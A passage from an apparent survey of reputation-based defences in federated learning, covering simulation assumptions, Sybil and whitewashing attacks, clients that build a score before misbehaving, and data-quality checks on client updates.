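Missing history cannot explain this failure, because every client in the FEMNIST run took part in every round, as in cross-silo training. Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between real writers, whose honest updates vary enough for a malicious one to blend in. That is plausible, but the test does not isolate the cause, because FEMNIST also has 62 classes, compared with ten in each of the other two datasets, and its run had three times as many clients.

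### How often a client comes back

Suppose a server selects $m$ of $N$ clients at random in each of $R$ rounds. A client then takes part $mR/N$ times on average. With $q = m/N$, the probability that it takes part at least twice is

$$1 - (1-q)^R - Rq\,(1-q)^{R-1}$$

The simulation of FLARE had 100 clients, ten per round and 200 rounds. For a larger population, Khan and colleagues used the posts of 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 50 users per round and 1,500 rounds. Random selection gives very different records in the two cases:

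| | 100 simulated clients | Stack Overflow users |
|---|---|---|
| Places to fill over all rounds | 2,000 | 75,000 |
| Average appearances per client | 20 | 0.22 |
| Never take part | almost none | 80% |
| Take part once | almost none | 18% |
| Take part twice or more | almost all | 2% |

In the small simulation, about 95% of clients take part between 12 and 28 times, so nearly every client builds up a usable record. Among the Stack Overflow users, only about 7,100 take part more than once. Roughly nine out of ten updates come from first-time participants, so a reputation score could use past behaviour for only about one in ten. Users would need about 137,000 rounds to average 20 appearances each.

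A newcomer's only reputation is its starting score, which researchers choose freely. Younesi and colleagues start every client at 0.5, as do Bouchiha and Blanc. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) starts every client at 1, the maximum, on the optimistic assumption that all are trustworthy. If most clients appear only once, a starting score of 0.5 treats them all as equally doubtful, while a starting score of 1 gives full trust to any attackers among them.

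Some scoring rules are fair only after a client has appeared in many rounds. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, the server lowers the reputation of every client in a round that made the model worse, and raises it, up to a maximum of 1, after successful rounds. Honest clients that share a round with an attacker are therefore penalised too, and recover as they take part in other rounds. If ten of 100 clients are attackers and each round includes ten clients, an honest client would share about 63% of its rounds with at least one attacker. Twenty appearances with different clients may be enough to separate honest clients from attackers, but after a single appearance, an honest client has the same score as an attacker from the same round.

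The Stack Overflow numbers are not unusually sparse for cross-device training. Avent and colleagues give typical scales of roughly a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 per round for 500 to 10,000 rounds. They describe the clients as stateless, meaning that each will probably take part only once in a training task, so the server should expect a fresh sample every round. Clients could participate repeatedly at the edge of these ranges. For example, a million devices with 5,000 per round for 10,000 rounds would average 50 appearances each.

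Real phones also come back more often than they would under random selection. In Google's older keyboard system, 8.5 million phones filled 19.5 million places, so each took part 2.3 times on average. If the server had drawn at random from all 35.5 million available phones, about 15 million different ones would have taken part. Presumably some owners charge their phones overnight on Wi-Fi more regularly than others. Still, two good rounds only raise a client's score in the beta reputation system from 0.5 to 0.75.

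Even when phones return, the server may be unable to recognise them. Avent and colleagues note that cross-device systems do not use client identifiers, and Wang and colleagues give privacy as one reason. In *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning*, Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022) distinguish between the requirement that the server can address a particular client and the requirement that the client takes part in more than one round. They write that reputation-based incentives that depend on earlier rounds are "impossible to implement" when clients are stateless. An incentive would also have little effect on a phone owner who does not expect the server to select the phone again.

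Khan and colleagues likewise call defences that need a consistent history incompatible with cross-device training, and they did not test FLDetector in that setting. Only 24% of the papers in their survey used a cross-device setting. A simulation with 100 permanent clients, ten of which take part in each round, matches neither standard setting because it combines the population of a cross-silo group with the sampling of a cross-device one. It might suit volunteers or a small fleet of vehicles, but the researcher should then state that this is the intended setting.

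### Attackers chosen and scripted by the researcher

To create malicious clients, a researcher typically picks some of the simulated clients and assigns them an attack. Younesi and colleagues give every client the same probability of being malicious. Sheikhi and colleagues assign attack types to a subset of their clients. A script then fixes when the attacks happen. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), a design for sharing warnings of cyberattacks between connected devices, includes one of the more elaborate scripts:

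| Simulation | Starting score | Malicious clients | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younesi and colleagues, "adaptive" attack | 0.5 | 5–30% | honest 70% of the time, attacking 30% |
| Bouchiha and Blanc, backdoor attacks | 0.5 | 6 of 20 | attack between rounds 60 and 80 |
| *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework* | 1.0 | 20% | attack from round 10, with some honest spells around rounds 40–50 |

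In the last of these, the attackers' scores fall below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients stay above 0.85. The score is a moving average with 90% of the weight on the past, so twelve consecutive marks of zero are enough to lower a client's score from 1.0 to below 0.3. The experiment shows that the check gave attackers low marks, but the shape of the curve, including the temporary recovery around round 40, follows from the averaging formula and the script.

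The script also determines whether a client's past can predict its future, which is the assumption behind any reputation system. Consider two simulated populations of 100 clients in which 30% of all updates are bad. In one, 30 clients misbehave in every round and the other 70 never do. In the other, every client misbehaves in a random 30% of its rounds. Assume a perfect check that marks each update correctly, and score the clients with the beta formula after ten rounds each:

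- In the population with permanent attackers, honest clients score 0.92 and attackers 0.08. The scores predict the next round perfectly.
- In the population where everyone misbehaves at random, most clients score between 0.50 and 0.83. These differences are pure chance, because every client is equally likely to misbehave next.

Two simulations can use the same scoring rule, check and share of bad updates, but differ in whether the bad updates keep coming from the same clients or from different clients each round. A researcher who scripts permanent attackers has therefore made reputation useful by design. Real clients probably fall between these two cases, since a badly adjusted scanner produces bad data until someone repairs it, while a user's mistyped label may never recur. The simulations don't show how common each pattern is.

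Drawing attackers at random also assumes that malicious clients are otherwise like honest ones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes how someone might gain control of many phones: by buying them, renting a network of hacked devices, or compromising a popular app and exploiting unpatched security holes. The last two methods would affect some kinds of phone more than others. If older phones are easier to hack and their owners also have unusual data, a reputation system could learn to give low scores to everyone with an old phone. A simulation that picks attackers at random cannot reveal this problem, because it removes the link between having a vulnerable phone and having unusual data.

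### How many attackers

The researcher also sets the share of attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier studies of untargeted poisoning usually had 50 to 100 clients, selected all of them in every round, and made 20–50% of them malicious. They contrasted this with Google's Android keyboard, which then had about a billion installations. To control 25% of those, an attacker would need 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion to buy at their estimate of about $25 per phone.

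For cross-device training, they considered data poisoning realistic for at most 0.1% of clients, and model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device, for at most 0.01%. They concluded that federated learning was highly robust in practice, even with plain averaging. But in their own experiments, plain averaging lost ten percentage points of accuracy on FEMNIST, from 83.4% to 73.4%, when 0.01% of clients sent manipulated updates. With simple defences, such as a limit on the size of each update, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of clients malicious.

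The meaning of a low reputation score depends on the share of clients that are attackers. In a typical setting, Bouchiha and Blanc's filter caught about 96% of attackers and wrongly rejected about 25% of honest clients. With six attackers among 20 clients, about 62% of the rejected updates come from attackers. If the same rates held in a population of a million with 0.1% attackers, the filter would reject 960 attackers and nearly 250,000 honest clients, so only about one in 260 rejected clients would be malicious. This overstates how badly a well-adjusted system would do, because a filter designed for rare attackers would reject fewer clients. Still, neither the threshold nor the meaning of a low score carries over from the simulation to a population where attackers are rare.

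Many studies go further and guarantee the attackers a fixed number of places in each round. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate that if ten places per round are filled at random from 100 clients, at least 71 clients would have to be malicious to have a 99% chance of filling at least four places. That figure treats the ten selections as independent. If the server picks ten different clients, the number falls to 69, which is still most of the population.

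They also note that some attacks assume a malicious client can act in several consecutive rounds. If one client in ten is selected each round, a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected in five particular consecutive rounds. Its appearances would instead be about ten rounds apart on average, and the shared model keeps changing between them, which makes it harder for the server to compare the client's new update with its previous ones.

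### Idealised and practical attacks

Chen and colleagues then measured how much such assumptions affect the results. They ran six backdoor attacks on six image, text and tabular datasets, using FedAvg with no defence and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In the idealised setting, clients had IID data (except on FEMNIST), equal computing power and reliable connections. In the practical setting, data followed a Dirichlet split, and some clients trained less or lost their connection. Attackers made up 1–10% of the population and, like other clients, took part only when randomly selected. They could not see honest clients' updates or scale up their own.

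In the idealised setting, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets. In the practical setting, success depended much more on the attack and the dataset:

| Dataset | Practical setting |
|---|---|
| Texas100 (tables) | One attack, EdgeCase, stayed effective. Three others were much weaker at every share of attackers. |
| Purchase100 (tables) | One attack, DBA, succeeded at one share of attackers, where the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed. Another was largely ineffective. |
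| CIFAR-10 (images), IMDB and AG News (text) | Several attacks still succeeded often. |

More attackers did not always make an attack more successful, and success often fluctuated between rounds. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged success over the last 10% of rounds instead of reporting only the final round. Otherwise, an attack that happens to peak in the final round would look more dangerous than it is.

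The study shows that conclusions about attacks can change when the assumptions change, but not which assumption matters most, since the practical setting altered several at once. It also did not test any reputation system. An attacker who appears rarely and succeeds irregularly would probably leave a less consistent record than one who attacks in every round, so scores that separate clients well in idealised simulations may do so less clearly in practical ones.

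The practical setting is also simulated, though its assumptions are more detailed and realistic. Except with FEMNIST, its 100 clients still hold slices of public datasets, and random draws from a normal distribution determine how slow each device is and how often it loses its connection.

### Who counts as honest

In a simulation, the researcher knows which clients are malicious. This knowledge does not depend on the reputation scores, so the researcher can use it to find scores that are wrong. The operator of a real system does not have this knowledge, so checking whether a low-scoring hospital is dishonest would require other evidence, such as an inspection of its scans.

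The list records the role the researcher assigned to each client, which is a poor guide to the quality of individual updates. An "adaptive" attacker sends good updates most of the time. If the server rejects one of these, it has correctly identified a malicious client but thrown away a useful contribution. The simulated honest clients usually have correct labels and intact images, so the test may omit the cases that are hardest for a real operator, such as an honest client with a faulty scanner or a hospital whose staff sincerely disagree with the others about a diagnosis.

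The measured error rate can also change with when an attack starts. Bouchiha and Blanc started the same backdoor attack at different points in training and measured how often Multi-Krum wrongly rejected honest clients. The rate was 7% when the attack began at the start of training, 18% when it began in round 30 and 26% in round 60. They suggest that a later start gives attackers more time to blend in.

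Most of the increase has a simpler explanation. Multi-Krum rejected seven of the 20 updates each round, whether or not anyone was attacking. When six attackers are active and it catches them all, it rejects only one of the 14 honest clients, or 7%. Before the attack begins, all seven rejected clients are behaving honestly. If the researcher starts the attack later, more of these rounds count towards the average, so the false positive rate rises even if the filter is no worse at recognising attackers.

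There is no standard of honesty when a simulation generates reputations from a filter's known error rates. Bouchiha and Blanc produced their final scores this way.

### What simulations can establish

Simulated reputation is still useful for comparing two scoring rules under exactly the same conditions, which an operator of a real system can rarely do. For example, a simulation can show which of two rules excludes an attacker sooner if the attacker is honest 70% of the time. This result is useful even if nobody knows how many real attackers behave that way, as long as the researcher states that it depends on that assumption.

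Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers assumed high shares of attackers mainly to study the worst case. A defence that preserves the model's accuracy when 30% of clients are attackers may well do so when only 1% are. Its effect on honest clients has to be assessed separately, as the calculation with a million clients showed.

Failures in a simulation are often more informative than successes. Simulated clients have permanent identities and follow simple scripts, and the server keeps complete records of them. If a history-based defence misses every attacker under these conditions, as FLDetector did with 300 real writers, there is little reason to expect it to work when clients come and go. If a defence succeeds, it remains unclear how much its success depended on these conditions.

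The argument is also much weaker for cross-silo training. A consortium of 20 hospitals meets the conditions of identity and repeated participation, and after 200 rounds each hospital can have a record of 200 updates. A simulation with 20 permanent clients reproduces these conditions accurately.

How hospitals behave, and why, remains uncertain. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in this setting, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. If so, a hospital's reputation would mostly reflect the quality of its data. Chen and colleagues suggest that large hospitals typically have more data and fewer misdiagnoses than small ones, and that patients with different diseases go to different hospitals. Errors, dataset size and patient mix would then stay connected for years. A simulation could include this pattern, but few of the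 scripts described here produce anything similar. Most give honest clients random slices of good data and assign bad behaviour separately.

### Making simulations more informative

Wang and colleagues advise researchers to name their intended application and choose settings that match it. For a reputation system, this means using a realistic number of clients, places and rounds, and reporting how often each client took part. A method for phones should work when 80% of clients never appear and most of the others appear once. A method for hospitals doesn't have to handle such sparse participation, but it should work with very few clients.

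Datasets already divided by real people are a better starting point than datasets split artificially into clients. Besides FEMNIST and Stack Overflow, Wang and colleagues use a set of landmark photographs in which each client is a person who contributed images to Wikipedia. Such datasets preserve real differences between people, but they contain no record of misconduct, so researchers still have to invent the attacks. The people in FEMNIST, for example, supplied handwriting and had no reason to deceive a server.

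A careful simulation would vary how persistently clients misbehave. The researcher could begin with clients that misbehave at random, as in the example above, and gradually make each client's behaviour more consistent. This would show how persistent misconduct has to be before using reputation works better than checking the current round alone. As a control, the researcher could shuffle the records among clients before each round. If the system performs just as well, the clients' histories are contributing nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar control, shuffling examples between clients, to see how much of an effect comes from differences in their data.

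Attackers should also be rare in cross-device simulations, and they should sometimes share a trait, such as an old type of phone or an unusual mix of data. Wang and colleagues suggest biased sampling to imitate how some devices are available more often than others. For fair comparisons, they recommend using the same sequence of selected clients for every method, then repeating the experiment with different random sequences. Otherwise, in a small population, the result may depend on whether the attackers happened to be selected early.

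Finally, researchers can report results for each client, because an average false positive rate can hide a few honest hospitals that fail the check every round. Only 4% of the papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed measured performance for each client.

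## Multiple identities and clients that change their behaviour

Most of the simulated attackers described so far follow a script and ignore their scores. A real participant who knows how the server computes reputation can plan around it. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, a textbook chapter on such planning, lists three threats. Participants with a bad record can start again under a new name, which economists call whitewashing. Participants who rate one another can give dishonest ratings. Participants can also run several identities, called Sybil identities, to improve their standing. Apart from these three threats, a client can earn a good score and then misbehave.

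### One party behind several clients

Extra identities matter most when the server limits what each client can do. If it caps the size of every update, a party with 30 identities can submit updates that add up to 30 times the cap. If it fills ten places per round at random from 100 clients, that party gets three places on average. A filter that keeps the updates closest to one another may favour the attacker's updates once its identities outnumber the honest clients and all send similar updates.

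Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked whether a computer that knows others only through their messages can tell that two identities belong to two different machines. Without a trusted authority, the only direct test is to set a task that one machine could not manage alone, such as solving many puzzles at once or storing a lot of data. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- A machine with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest acceptable machine can pass as $\rho$ machines.
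- If the tests do not all happen at the same time, one machine can pass as any number of machines by taking them one after another.
- If $q$ accepted identities can vouch for a new one, $q$ dishonest machines can introduce as many false identities as they like.
- If the honest machines run their tests at different times, even the weakest machine can obtain one identity for every $q$ honest machines. With 1,000 honest machines and ten vouchers per newcomer, that makes 100 identities.

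These limits apply to federated learning if the server accepts anyone who connects. The server cannot use training as the test, because an attacker can skip it without being noticed. If a puzzle is easy enough for an old phone to solve, a data centre can solve it trivially. The server also contacts only a few clients in each round, so one machine could take the test as a different client each time.

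However, Douceur's proof assumes that no trusted authority exists, and federated learning has a central server that could act as one. In a consortium of hospitals, each member's identity is established by contract. For phones, remote attestation can tie each identity to a genuine device. At Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate of $25 per phone, 1,000 identities would then cost about $25,000, which is an obstacle but not a prohibitive one. Tying each identity to a different person is harder. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for doing this, and that in practice someone has to check identities by hand or in person. Projects that let any volunteer join come closest to Douceur's assumptions.

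### New names and newcomers

A client gains from returning under a new name whenever its score has fallen below the starting score. If newcomers start at 0.5, this applies to every client below 0.5, but if they start at 1, it applies to every client that has lost any reputation.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much this harms everyone else. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the full record of every name. After each period, a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers arrives.

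If nobody can change names, players can refuse to cooperate with known cheats, and nearly everyone cooperates. If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so a newcomer has to be worse off than a player with a good record. In the convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues, newcomers cooperate while established players may cheat them. They proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable convention achieves an average payoff noticeably above

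$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ this is about 0.95, compared with 1 for full cooperation. The loss is about half a unit per player over a lifetime, and honest newcomers bear much of it. In theory, players could avoid the loss by distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated. In a large population, though, somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, so newcomers would rarely be trusted.

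The result fits hospitals better than phones. The proof requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.3, so players must stay for more than three periods on average, and few phones take part that often. The result also fits poorly when a saboteur only wants to damage one model, because that saboteur has no future reputation to protect.

Another difference is that established players in Friedman and Resnick's model gain part of what newcomers lose. In federated learning, dues usually take the form of a low starting score, which gives a newcomer's update less weight, and nobody gains from the reduction. If the newcomer is a hospital with unusual patients, the reduction also delays the shared model's learning from data it lacks. Friedman and Resnick found that slow starts of this kind are less efficient than dues that benefit established players.

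*A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (2025) measured the delay in a simulation. With a fixed starting score, new honest clients had less than half the normal weight at first and needed more than 40 rounds to match the reputation of established clients. Setting the starting score from a client's first five rounds cut this to 20 rounds, but a malicious client returning under a new identity would get the same benefit.

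The server could instead charge for each new identity. Friedman and Resnick show why one fee rarely suits everyone. Suppose players stay for ten periods on average, so taking part is worth at most 10 units to them, and a fee of 100 units burdens a wealthy player only as much as a fee of 1 unit burdens a poor one. Cheating once gains 1 extra unit. To deter the wealthy player from cheating and then buying a new identity, the fee must be about 100 units, which no poor player would pay. A fee high enough to deter a large company could keep out a small clinic. A refundable deposit would be fairer to clients that behave well, but the server would have to decide who forfeits it, and a false positive would cost an honest clinic its deposit.

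Friedman and Resnick propose a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once for a given community. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature reaches the letter inside. A federated server could then keep a lasting record of a client without learning who the client is. However, this would also prevent a client with an undeserved bad score from starting again.

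### Building up a score before misbehaving

A client that keeps one name can still use a good record to cover later misbehaviour. How much it can get away with depends on how the rule balances gains and losses. Younesi and colleagues meant FLARE's scores to rise by 0.05 after a clean round and fall by 0.15 after a flagged one. Taking that rule by itself, if the server flags a client in a share $f$ of its rounds, the average change per round is

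$$0.05\,(1-f) - 0.15\,f = 0.05 - 0.20\,f$$

This is zero at $f = 0.25$, so the score rises on average if the server flags fewer than a quarter of the client's rounds.

The client can misbehave more often than that, because no check catches every bad round. If it misbehaves in a share $p$ of its rounds, and the check catches a share $d$ of bad rounds and wrongly flags a share $e$ of good ones, then the share of its rounds that are flagged is $f = dp + e(1-p)$. With a check that catches 80% of bad rounds and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the client's score stays level when it misbehaves in about 27% of its rounds. If the check catches only half of the bad rounds, this rises to 44%. If it catches fewer than a quarter, the client can misbehave in every round and its score will still rise.

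The obvious response is a harsher penalty. With a gain $g$ and a loss $l$, the break-even point is $g/(g+l)$, so a larger loss lowers it. The same loss also applies to honest clients that the check sometimes flags:

| Loss per flagged round | Break-even share of flagged rounds | Average change, honest client flagged in 5% of rounds | Average change, honest client flagged in 20% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
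| 0.15 | 25% | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| 0.45 | 10% | +0.025 | −0.050 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0 | −0.150 |

A rate of 20% is plausible, since Bouchiha and Blanc's filter usually rejected honest clients more often than that when attackers were present. With a loss of 0.45, the reputation of an honest client flagged in 22% of rounds would fall from 0.5 to zero in about eight rounds. If a hospital with unusual patients failed the check half the time, its reputation would fall even with the mildest penalty in the table. A harsher penalty therefore helps only if the check rarely flags honest clients.

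Limiting how much past good behaviour counts towards a client's score also helps. Under the plain beta formula, a client with 1,000 good rounds still has a score of 0.91 after 100 consecutive bad ones. With Jia and colleagues' forgetting factor of 0.95, a client with a long perfect record drops below 0.5 after 14 bad rounds, even if it is an honest hospital with a faulty scanner.

*A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework* tested clients that behaved honestly for the first 60 of 200 rounds and then did only a fifth of the agreed training. Their scores stayed high until the switch and then fell sharply. This is the easiest case to detect, because the clients switched once and never tried to repair their scores. The paper acknowledges that clients that are honest for long periods and misbehave only occasionally are harder to detect. The paper's printed formula adds the variability of a client's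 update size to the score, which would reward erratic clients, but presumably the software subtracts it.

Jia and colleagues likewise analysed only nodes (computers) that misbehave at a constant rate. In a run with 1,000 nodes, a fifth were unreliable and failed 40% of the time. After about 50 rounds, the honest nodes had scores above 0.85 and the unreliable ones below 0.40. Under the printed formula, a node that passes 60% of its rounds should end up near 0.6, so either the unreliable nodes failed more often than stated or the software used a harsher rule.

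### Small biases over many rounds

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives the strongest argument against ignoring clients' history and judging each round separately, which a server might do to stop a patient client from exploiting its record. "Byzantine" is the technical term for participants that may behave arbitrarily.

Honest updates vary from round to round even if all clients have the same kind of data, because each client trains on random batches. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for some parameter, and an attacker shifts its own update by $0.2\sigma$ in every round. In any single round the shift is invisible. But the noise averages out over time and the shift does not. Over $T$ rounds, the average of an honest client's noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$:

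| Rounds | Standard deviation of the average noise | Attacker's average shift | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\sigma$ | $0.2\sigma$ | 0.2 |
| 100 | $0.1\sigma$ | $0.2\sigma$ | 2 |
| 400 | $0.05\sigma$ | $0.2\sigma$ | 4 |

The damage adds up in the same way, since every shift pushes the shared model in the same direction. Karimireddy and colleagues considered all methods that would give the same result if someone shuffled the updates among the clients in each round, which means they cannot use any client's history. They proved that for some training problems, attackers can keep every such method a fixed distance from the best model, however long training lasts.

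Their remedy uses each client's history without assigning reputation scores. Each client sends a moving average of its training steps instead of only the latest one. Putting 90% of the weight on past steps reduces the noise to about 23% of its original size, which makes a bias much harder to hide. The server then limits how far any client's average can move the model. It does not label anyone as malicious, so an honest client does not carry a bad record into the next round.

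The remedy depends on clients taking part repeatedly, which rules out most phones. The theory also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. If they don't, averaging makes a hospital with unusual patients stand out as clearly as an attacker.

Jia and colleagues tested their reputation system against ALIE, the attack that keeps malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones, with 20% of nodes malicious. The system reached 67.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.4% for Krum, which has no memory. They credit the system's long memory for the improvement, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because their system also tests updates on a public set of images, while Krum uses only the distances between updates.

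### Clients that resemble each other too closely

FoolsGold treats unusually similar updates as a sign of Sybil identities, while outlier tests usually look for unusually different ones. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) introduced it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, reasoning that Sybil identities working towards one goal send similar updates, whereas honest clients with different data do not. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. A client whose total closely resembles another's gets less weight. A correction reduces the penalty for honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil identity.

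The method does not need to know how many attackers there are, and adding identities does not help an attacker if they all behave alike. It works well for the hospital with unusual patients, because no other client resembles it. It hurts honest clients with similar data, such as two hospitals that serve the same city with the same type of scanner. In the Fang split, where whole groups of honest clients hold nearly the same mix of data, many of them could look like Sybil identities. The method also misses an attacker with only one identity, because no other client behaves like it.

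*A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework* penalises a group of clients only if their updates are similar and the group deviates from the overall direction of training. In simulations with groups of three to five colluding clients, it detected 85% of the groups, with fewer than 5% false positives. The second condition should protect similar hospitals with ordinary patients, but two hospitals that share an unusual patient population would still meet both conditions.

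### Clients that rate one another

In systems without a central server, participants send their models directly to one another, and each combines the models it receives. Since no participant sees everything, they may rely on each other's ratings, which lets dishonest participants praise accomplices and discredit rivals.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, treated participants' ratings of each other as a network of links. They called a reputation system symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of links. Traupman explains that relabelling the participants in such a system does not affect the scores. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric system is safe from Sybil identities. An attacker can create false identities that rate each other in the same pattern as the real participants, so the copy of the best-rated participant must get the same score as the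 original.

The solution is to calculate scores from one participant's viewpoint, following the ratings outwards. One method treats ratings as pipes and measures the maximum flow from that participant to each of the others. False identities that connect to the honest network only through the attacker then cannot score higher than the attacker.

Even so, each false identity may score as high as the attacker. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, therefore compare the total reputation of all the attacker's identities with what the attacker earned honestly. If an attacker earns a score of 10 through real work, 100 false identities can each get 10, for a total of 1,000. Maximum flow fails this stricter test. Stannat and colleagues set out conditions that rule out such unlimited gains, but note that useless systems can meet them too.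 For example, a system that gives everyone a score of zero would meet them.

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no reputation system can be general, free of trusted parties and resistant to Sybil identities at once. Ordinary federated learning relies on a trusted server. A server that tests updates on its own data does not need ratings, so Cheng and Friedman's result does not apply to it directly. A server that scores clients by agreement with the majority is more exposed, because it treats all identities alike and one party can create enough of them to form a majority.

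Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi, in *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), avoid false reports by having each client rely only on its own experience. Each client records how often another client sent its model when asked, how often that model passed a Multi-Krum filter, and how often the two exchanged requests. In simulations with 20 and 50 clients, selfish clients that shared fewer models also received fewer and reached lower accuracy. Herath and colleagues also present the system as a defence against malicious clients, but their experiments included none.

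This scoring puts newcomers at a disadvantage. All scores start at zero, and the formula multiplies a client's other ratings by the share of requests it has answered. A client that joins late has answered no requests because it has received none. Established clients send their requests to the eight highest-ranked others, so the newcomer may never get a chance to prove itself. The experiments did not reveal this problem because all clients started together.

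Pooling the ratings would let newcomers build a record faster, but it brings back the problem of false reports. *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning* (von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which ten nodes stored their ratings on a distributed ledger, a shared database that no single node can secretly alter. The ratings stored there can still be false. Each node rates another by how similar their models are. When four malicious nodes added noise to their models, they rated one another more highly than the honest nodes did, because their corrupted models were alike. The system still kept accuracy high when up to half the nodes were malicious.

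In a separate test, some nodes began submitting random ratings in round five. Their reputations fell to zero and their models no longer counted. The printed rule does not explain this result, because it penalises nodes that receive unusual ratings, not nodes that give them. It could therefore penalise honest nodes that receive false ratings. If every node rated the others at 90 out of 100, except that three nodes gave one honest node a zero, that node's average would fall to 60. The rule would treat it as an outlier and, with the printed constants, cut its score to about 1. Random ratings are also easier to notice than a few false ones aimed at a single node.

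Jia and colleagues added 300 false (Sybil) identities to a network of 1,000 honest nodes that vote on whether to accept each new model. With votes weighted by reputation, the network made the correct decision 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when each new identity instead had to solve a puzzle before voting. The puzzle took five seconds of computing time, so one processor could create all 300 identities in 25 minutes. A harder puzzle might have done better.

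To block a decision that needs 67% of the votes, an attacker would need about 490 identities if votes were equal and about 840 if they were weighted by reputation. The increase is limited because newcomers start with a reputation of 0.5, while established honest nodes have about 0.85. For the most important votes, Jia and colleagues also make newcomers wait 100 cycles, which delays honest newcomers as well. They did not analyse attackers who behave well while they wait.

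## Judging data quality in each round

Every reputation system needs an assessment of each round, which usually comes from a data-quality check. The server can test the updates it receives, or each client can test its own data before training. The result of either test depends on how the operator defines quality.

### Four meanings of quality

Researchers use the term for at least four properties of a dataset:

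- Its labels are correct. Every scan marked as healthy really shows no bleeding.
- It is complete. Few records lack a value such as the patient's age.
- It is relevant to the task. Knee X-rays do not help a model that reads brain scans, however accurate their labels.
- It is useful to the current model. Training on it makes the model better now, which depends on what the model has already learned.

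Suppose that the hospital with unusual patients and the hospital with falsified labels both fill in every field. The table compares them with an ordinary, honest hospital late in training:

| Hospital | Correct labels | Complete | Relevant | Useful now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual patients | yes | yes | yes | yes for similar patients, perhaps not for others |
| Falsified labels | no | yes | yes | no |
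| Ordinary patients, late in training | yes | yes | yes | hardly |

A completeness check would pass the falsified data. A usefulness check on ordinary patients might fail the hospital whose data the model most needs.

Faulty data can even be useful. In *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) trained an image model with ten simulated clients and damaged part of the data at up to eight of them. Randomly mislabeling 60% of the images at eight clients reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.7% to 31.1%. Adding visual noise to the same share of images instead raised accuracy slightly, from 69.7% to 70.8%. The noise probably worked like the distortions that engineers often add to training images on purpose.

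The two faults also show up differently. Loss depends on the supplied label, while uncertainty measures the model's lack of confidence in its prediction for the image, whatever the label. Scott and colleagues calculated how often each signal ranked a damaged example as more suspicious than a clean one from the same client, where random guessing would give 0.5.

| Fault | Dataset | Loss | Uncertainty |
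|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Wrong labels | SVHN | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Noisy images | CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Noisy images | SVHN | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Uncertainty doesn't help with wrong labels because the model can be quite sure that a picture shows a cat when the label says dog. Loss does help, but less so as wrong labels become more common. On CIFAR-10 its figure fell from 0.93 in the mildest case to 0.70 in the worst, presumably because the model had started to learn the wrong labels. Random errors are fairly easy to detect. The experiments did not include consistent errors, such as a hospital always marking bleeding scans as healthy, which a model can learn as a rule.

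Ranking whole clients is less reliable than ranking examples within one client. As a control, Scott and colleagues ranked the clients whose data they had chosen to damage, using runs where all the data was clean. The figures ranged from 0.36 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10, although there was no damage to detect. Honest clients got different scores simply because they held different data.

### Testing updates on reference data

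The most direct check on the server uses reference data, a small trusted dataset that the server holds. It takes four steps:

1. The server measures the shared model's loss on the reference data.
2. It applies one client's update to a copy of the model.
3. It measures the copy's loss on the same data.
4. It accepts the update if the loss fell, and rejects it or reduces its weight if the loss rose.

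In a common variant, the server combines all the updates in the round, combines them again without one client's, and compares the two models. This measures what the client adds to the others. Two hospitals with nearly identical data can both look dispensable, because each makes up for the other when it is left out.

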